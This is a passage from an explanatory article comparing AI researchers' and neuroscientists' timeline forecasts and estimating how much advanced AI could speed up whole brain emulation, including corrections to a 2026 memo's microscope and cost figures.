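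Comparing the two groups on the same target would require neuroscientists' dates for human-level AI or AI researchers' dates for emulation. Navarro-Peña and colleagues didn't ask about AI, but they recommend that someone do so. Human-level AI can't arrive later than a faithful human emulation, but it could arrive much earlier, so a neuroscientist who gives 2125 for emulation can consistently give any earlier date for AI, even 2035. This limit doesn't apply to AI Impacts' definition of high-level machine intelligence, which requires machines to be cheaper than human workers. The first emulation might cost billions of dollars and run slowly, so it might not meet that definition.

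The remaining gap could therefore be zero, or many decades in either direction, and we cannot narrow it with existing data. Even so, most of the 83 years probably comes from the difference in targets, because emulating a brain requires brain data that nobody can yet collect, and building AI does not. An AI researcher who knew this might well give a late date for emulation too.

The Forecasting Research Institute's experts and superforecasters have very different backgrounds, but their medians were only three years apart when they answered the same question under the same definition. Neither group consists of neuroscientists, so the comparison shows only that people in different professions don't always give different dates.

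### The record of earlier forecasts

Two other surveys help show how AI researchers' expectations have changed. *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) reports a poll whose first results appeared in 2014. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) covers a late 2019 survey in which human-level machine intelligence meant the ability to do all or almost all tasks that people can do.

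| When researchers answered | Source | Even odds by |
|---|---|---|
| By 2014 | Müller and Bostrom | 2040–2050 |
| 2016 | Portfolio, on AI Impacts' survey | 2061 |
| Late 2019 | *Forecasting AI Progress* | 2060 |
| 2022 | Portfolio, on AI Impacts' survey | 2059 |
| 2023 | Portfolio, on AI Impacts' survey | 2047 |
| December 2024 | Portfolio, on AI Impacts' survey | 2042 |

It is too early to judge the accuracy of any of these dates. The 2016 respondents also gave a 10% chance that high-level machine intelligence would arrive by 2025. It did not, but if their estimate was right, there was a 90% chance that it wouldn't.

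Their shorter forecasts are easier to check. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* reports that the 352 respondents expected AI to reach 20 of 32 milestones within ten years. One was writing a high-school essay, which they expected around 2026. Students were using ChatGPT for this within weeks of its release in late 2022, so that forecast was more than three years too late.

By 2019, researchers had brought forward their forecasts for several near-term milestones, but their date for human-level AI had barely moved. The 2019 team resurveyed some of the 2016 respondents and found that the group's date had moved later, from 2062 to 2076, although the sample was too small for the change to be statistically significant. This suggests that people did not base their long-range dates on the milestones, since expecting faster progress on the early steps should have brought the final date closer.

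The largest shift came between 2022 and 2023, when the date moved 12 years earlier in 14 months. ChatGPT and GPT-4 came out in that period, which probably explains most of the change. AI Impacts also expanded its invitations from two publication venues to six, but its *FAQ* describes the surveys as otherwise very similar.

All three revisions in AI Impacts' series moved the date earlier. Forecasters who already take the available evidence into account should be about as likely to move a date later as earlier, so the 2016 and 2022 dates were probably too late. Researchers may also have since overreacted to impressive chatbots. Müller and Bostrom's respondents gave dates close to the current one before any of these revisions, so forecasts have not moved steadily earlier over the full record.

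The best-known forecasts of emulation, Markram's for a human brain by 2019 and Dalrymple's for the worm by 2020, were too early. Both men were promoting or running their own projects, so their errors are weak evidence of how well neuroscientists in general judge timelines. The 2024 survey should eventually provide a better test, starting with the worm. The median participant gave a 10% chance of emulating it by 2035 and a 50% chance by 2045.

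## Could advanced AI speed up brain emulation?

If AI beats people at every task in 2042, as AI researchers forecast, and the first human brain emulation arrives in 2125, as neuroscientists forecast, AI could do the neuroscience for the 83 years in between. But many emulation forecasts rely on trends, such as the falling cost of mapping a neuron, from decades when people did the research. Those trends may not hold once AI does the research, and nobody knows how many of the neuroscientists allowed for this. Current trends are a better guide if emulation projects reach the human brain before human-level AI exists.

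### Digital and physical work

How much AI could help depends on the type of work. Better programs and more computing power could speed up the digital steps in emulation, such as aligning images, tracing neurons, fitting models to data and designing experiments. Researchers must also fix, expand, stain and image tissue, grow neurons in dishes and test their methods on animals. The speed of this physical work depends largely on chemistry and biology. For example, testing whether a mouse remembers something for a month takes at least a month.

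Suppose an emulation programme needs 12 years of digital work and then 8 years of physical work. If AI makes the digital work 100 times faster, those 12 years shrink to about six weeks. The physical work still takes 8 years, so the whole programme is only about two and a half times faster, and speeding up the digital work further could save at most another six weeks.

Money can shorten some of the physical work, since twice as many microscopes can image a brain in half the time. The table assumes that imaging takes six of the eight years of physical work and that waiting for chemicals, cells and animals takes the other two.

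| Each row adds one change | Digital work | Imaging | Waiting | Total years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Today's methods | 12 | 6 | 2 | 20 |
| AI does digital work 100 times faster | 0.12 | 6 | 2 | 8.1 |
| The team buys ten times as many microscopes | 0.12 | 0.6 | 2 | 2.7 |
| AI picks better experiments, which halves the waiting | 0.12 | 0.6 | 1 | 1.7 |

These numbers are invented, but the pattern doesn't depend on them. Once AI has sped up the digital work, the date depends mainly on how much equipment the team has and how many rounds of slow experiments it needs.

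### What has AI sped up so far?

AI could plausibly make tracing neurons a hundred times faster. The *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* describes a 2019 project in which Motta and colleagues spent 4,000 person-hours, mostly correcting software errors, to map a 90 by 90 by 60 micrometre block of mouse cortex. That is about 120 cubic micrometres an hour. Google's PATHFINDER handles 67,200 cubic micrometres an hour, according to Schons, or about 550 times as much. The comparison is rough because the teams corrected different errors in different images.

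Experts interviewed for *The State of Brain Emulation Report 2025 Launched* were optimistic that machine learning would eventually remove the proofreading bottleneck. But as of 2026, Probe-EM had saved only a third of the manual work, and even a fly's brain still took years to proofread.

AI can also get more out of each recording. In 2025 Wang and colleagues trained a neural network to simulate the mouse visual cortex, though not to emulate it, by predicting how its neurons respond to films. They trained a shared core on data from eight mice, then retrained only the input and output stages for each new animal. This gave better predictions than training a separate network for every mouse.

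AI can sometimes replace laboratory work altogether. The study introducing LICONN, the method that enlarges tissue for light microscopes, used stained samples to train a network to predict the locations of certain synaptic proteins from the shape of the tissue alone. The predictions were highly accurate on new data. Researchers need not stain and image the proteins that software can predict. So far, this has been shown for only a few synaptic markers.

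AI companies are already partners in some of the largest mapping projects. Google Research joined a $33 million effort led by Harvard to map ten cubic millimetres of mouse hippocampus. Changes in US government funding seem to have disrupted the project in early 2025, although the technical work appeared to continue. Google also worked on the young zebrafish map, which is still unfinished after seven years. AI has greatly shortened individual steps in mapping, but whole projects still take years.

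### How long would superintelligent AI need?

*Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition*, a 2026 memo on the forum LessWrong, estimates how long emulation would take if AI far more capable than people arrived tomorrow. It assumes this AI would make tracing and proofreading almost free, leaving three physical stages.

| Stage | Time | What takes the time |
|---|---|---|
| Learn how neurons and synapses change with activity | 3–12 months | Each batch of lab-grown neurons needs one to three months to mature, and researchers need two to four batches |
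| Test the method on mice | 2–4 months | Researchers must scan at least one mouse brain, emulate it and compare its behaviour, probably more than once |
| Scan a human brain | 2–4 months | Tissue preparation and imaging |

The stages must mostly happen in order, so they add up to 7 to 20 months. The author calls six months very optimistic and thinks more than a year is realistic. A cautious team might also test the method on monkeys first. Even so, if the AI researchers' date of 2042 is right and someone starts immediately, a human emulation could exist by 2044, about 80 years before the neuroscientists' median.

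The first stage could take longest because small errors in the learning rules may have large effects. Benzodiazepines, a class of sedatives, impair memory formation, and changing a single amino acid in one enzyme measurably affects how people think. The author expects an emulation with slightly wrong rules to remain coherent but drift from the original person, as someone might after years on a drug. This drift matters most for a copy of an individual and would be hard to detect in a test lasting a few weeks.

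### Checking the memo's figures

The author wrote the memo with help from Anthropic's Claude and describes the appendices as mostly Claude's work. Many of the inputs come from the *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, so readers can check them.

The main unit is the microscope-year, the work one microscope does in a year of continuous running. The memo gives these figures for a human brain:

| Method | Microscope-years |
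|---|---|
| Electron microscopes with 91 beams | 190,000 |
| LICONN with a standard light microscope | 900,000 |
| LICONN with much faster optics | 16,000 |

The arithmetic is right. At LICONN's speed, one standard microscope images about 1.3 cubic millimetres a year, and a human brain has a volume of 1.2 million cubic millimetres. The faster optics come from ExA-SPIM, a microscope that captures 946 million data points a second, 56 times LICONN's rate.

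The inputs are less certain. The memo says that 20 electron microscopes took four years to scan a mouse brain, but nobody has done this. The *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* gives it as a projection. The same report also says that imaging a mouse brain in five years would take 40 to 50 microscopes. That is 200 to 250 microscope-years instead of 80, and it would raise the human figure to about half a million.

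The lowest figure, 16,000, depends on combining ExA-SPIM's speed with LICONN's resolution, which nobody has demonstrated. ExA-SPIM reached its speed on tissue expanded only fourfold, and could distinguish details about 250 nanometres apart, compared with about 20 nanometres for LICONN. A new lens and greater expansion may improve ExA-SPIM's resolution to between 50 and 150 nanometres, which is still not quite fine enough to trace every neuron.

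The appendices contain plainer mistakes. Blocks of brain one millimetre wide are listed as 16 centimetres wide after 16-fold expansion, when they would be 1.6 centimetres. The gel being processed at any one time would therefore take up about 27 litres, not 26 cubic metres. The appendices also allow 6.5 hours to image each block, but LICONN took that long to image a thousandth of one. Even with the faster optics, a block would take about five days.

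The time for chemical preparation is also unclear. The main text gives a minimum of several weeks, but the appendices give four to five days per block, including imaging. The 2025 report also gives four to five days, but for slices 50 to 70 micrometres thick. The memo's blocks are 14 to 20 times thicker, and the time a chemical takes to soak in grows roughly with the square of the thickness. Several weeks is therefore the safer assumption, unless the team cuts thinner slices and handles many more of them.

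The number of microscopes is a bigger problem. To finish 16,000 microscope-years of imaging in two to four months, the team would need 48,000 to 96,000 machines. At ExA-SPIM's price of $175,000 to $250,000 each, they would cost $8 billion to $24 billion. The memo estimates that factories now make a few hundred comparable microscopes a year, so production would have to increase enormously during the first two stages. The memo describes this as a modest industrial task because the machines are simple. That may be right, but a delay in manufacturing would directly delay the human scan.

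The mouse stage is much less demanding, because a mouse brain would take about seven microscope-years to image with the same optics, so 80 microscopes could image one in a month. These corrections don't rule out an emulation within two years of superintelligent AI, but most of them make 7 months look less likely than 20.

### Reasons to expect a modest speed-up

Schons expects AI to help enormously with some steps but doubts that the gains will multiply across a process with dozens of interdependent steps. If 30 steps each have a 95% chance of working the first time, the chance that all of them do is only 21%. A flaw in the staining might not be discovered until months later, when the finished model behaves wrongly, and the team would have to start again with new tissue.

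He also points out that people learn much of the work through years in the laboratory, that the equipment is expensive, and that research on human brains raises ethical questions. The argument from hands-on experience is stronger against AI that can only read, write and program than against AI that can do every task better than people, because the second kind would learn laboratory skills too.

A new discovery could also make the job larger. Schons suggests that an accurate model of a neuron might need hundreds of molecular labels instead of a few. Expansion microscopy can show about four to six labels per imaging pass, so 200 labels would take 33 to 50 passes. If every pass needed full resolution, the 16,000 microscope-years would become 530,000 to 800,000. Software that predicts labels from the tissue's shape could avoid some of these passes, but only after researchers had stained enough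 tissue to train it.

Even with the digital work automated, mapping a human brain would be expensive. Schons assumes that software will soon do nearly all the proofreading, and still extrapolates a cost of about $100 billion for the first human connectome. Better algorithms also would not fix the shortage of experimental data, which MxSchons GmbH's *Press & Media* names as the main barrier to better brain models.

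### The case for a larger speed-up

The strongest argument for a larger speed-up is that the amount of physical work and the money available for it could both change. AI companies already attract hundreds of billions of dollars. The memo accepts that spending on this scale would bring emulation forward substantially, even before human-level AI, but considers such spending unlikely. A single year of it would cover even Schons's $100 billion connectome. It would pay for microscopes, animals and staff, though it could not make a neuron mature in a week. It would also fund several approaches at once, so that one failure would not stop the programme.

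Molecular simulation might avoid most of that wait. Researchers would simulate the molecules in a synapse and infer the learning rules from the results, instead of growing neurons, stimulating them and measuring the response. The author estimates that a simulated measurement now costs 1,000 to 10,000 times as much as a physical one. The prices in the appendices, $20,000 to $2 million for a simulated measurement and $30 to $100 for a physical one, give a wider range of 200 to about 67,000 times.

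The higher end may even be too low. The estimate starts from a 2025 simulation of a single dendritic spine by Bartol and colleagues, which took one supercomputer node about ten days to simulate ten seconds of the spine's chemistry. The appendices convert this to 2,400 hours on one processor core, which implies a node with ten cores, but modern nodes usually have several times as many.

But a simulation shows every molecule at every moment, whereas a physical measurement destroys the cell and captures only one moment, so the memo counts one simulation as worth 10 to 100 experiments. AI could also invent cheaper ways to simulate molecules, but could do little to lower the cost of growing a cell. If simulations replaced all but one batch of neurons, used to confirm the results, the first stage would take one to three months and the whole sequence 5 to 11 months. This route is still unproven,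 since the 2025 simulation covered only one chain of reactions.

Researchers could also do some of the slow work before advanced AI arrives. The author estimates that even 20 more years of work by the whole field would save only about three months, because AI would quickly outdo most of it. That seems too pessimistic if physical work is the bottleneck. Months of recordings from living mice, tested staining methods and a microscope factory would still be useful. The author's best reply is that nobody yet knows which measurements are needed to work out the learning rules, so much of the data might be the wrong kind.

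Someone would also have to want an emulation. The memo estimates that running one would cost $20,000 to $80,000 an hour, making its work tens to hundreds of times more expensive than a person's and far more expensive than an AI's. Companies with human-level AI would therefore have little commercial reason to build emulations for ordinary work. Medical research, curiosity about the brain and the wish to preserve particular people would still be reasons to build them, but those projects would have to compete with others for AI systems, laboratories and money.
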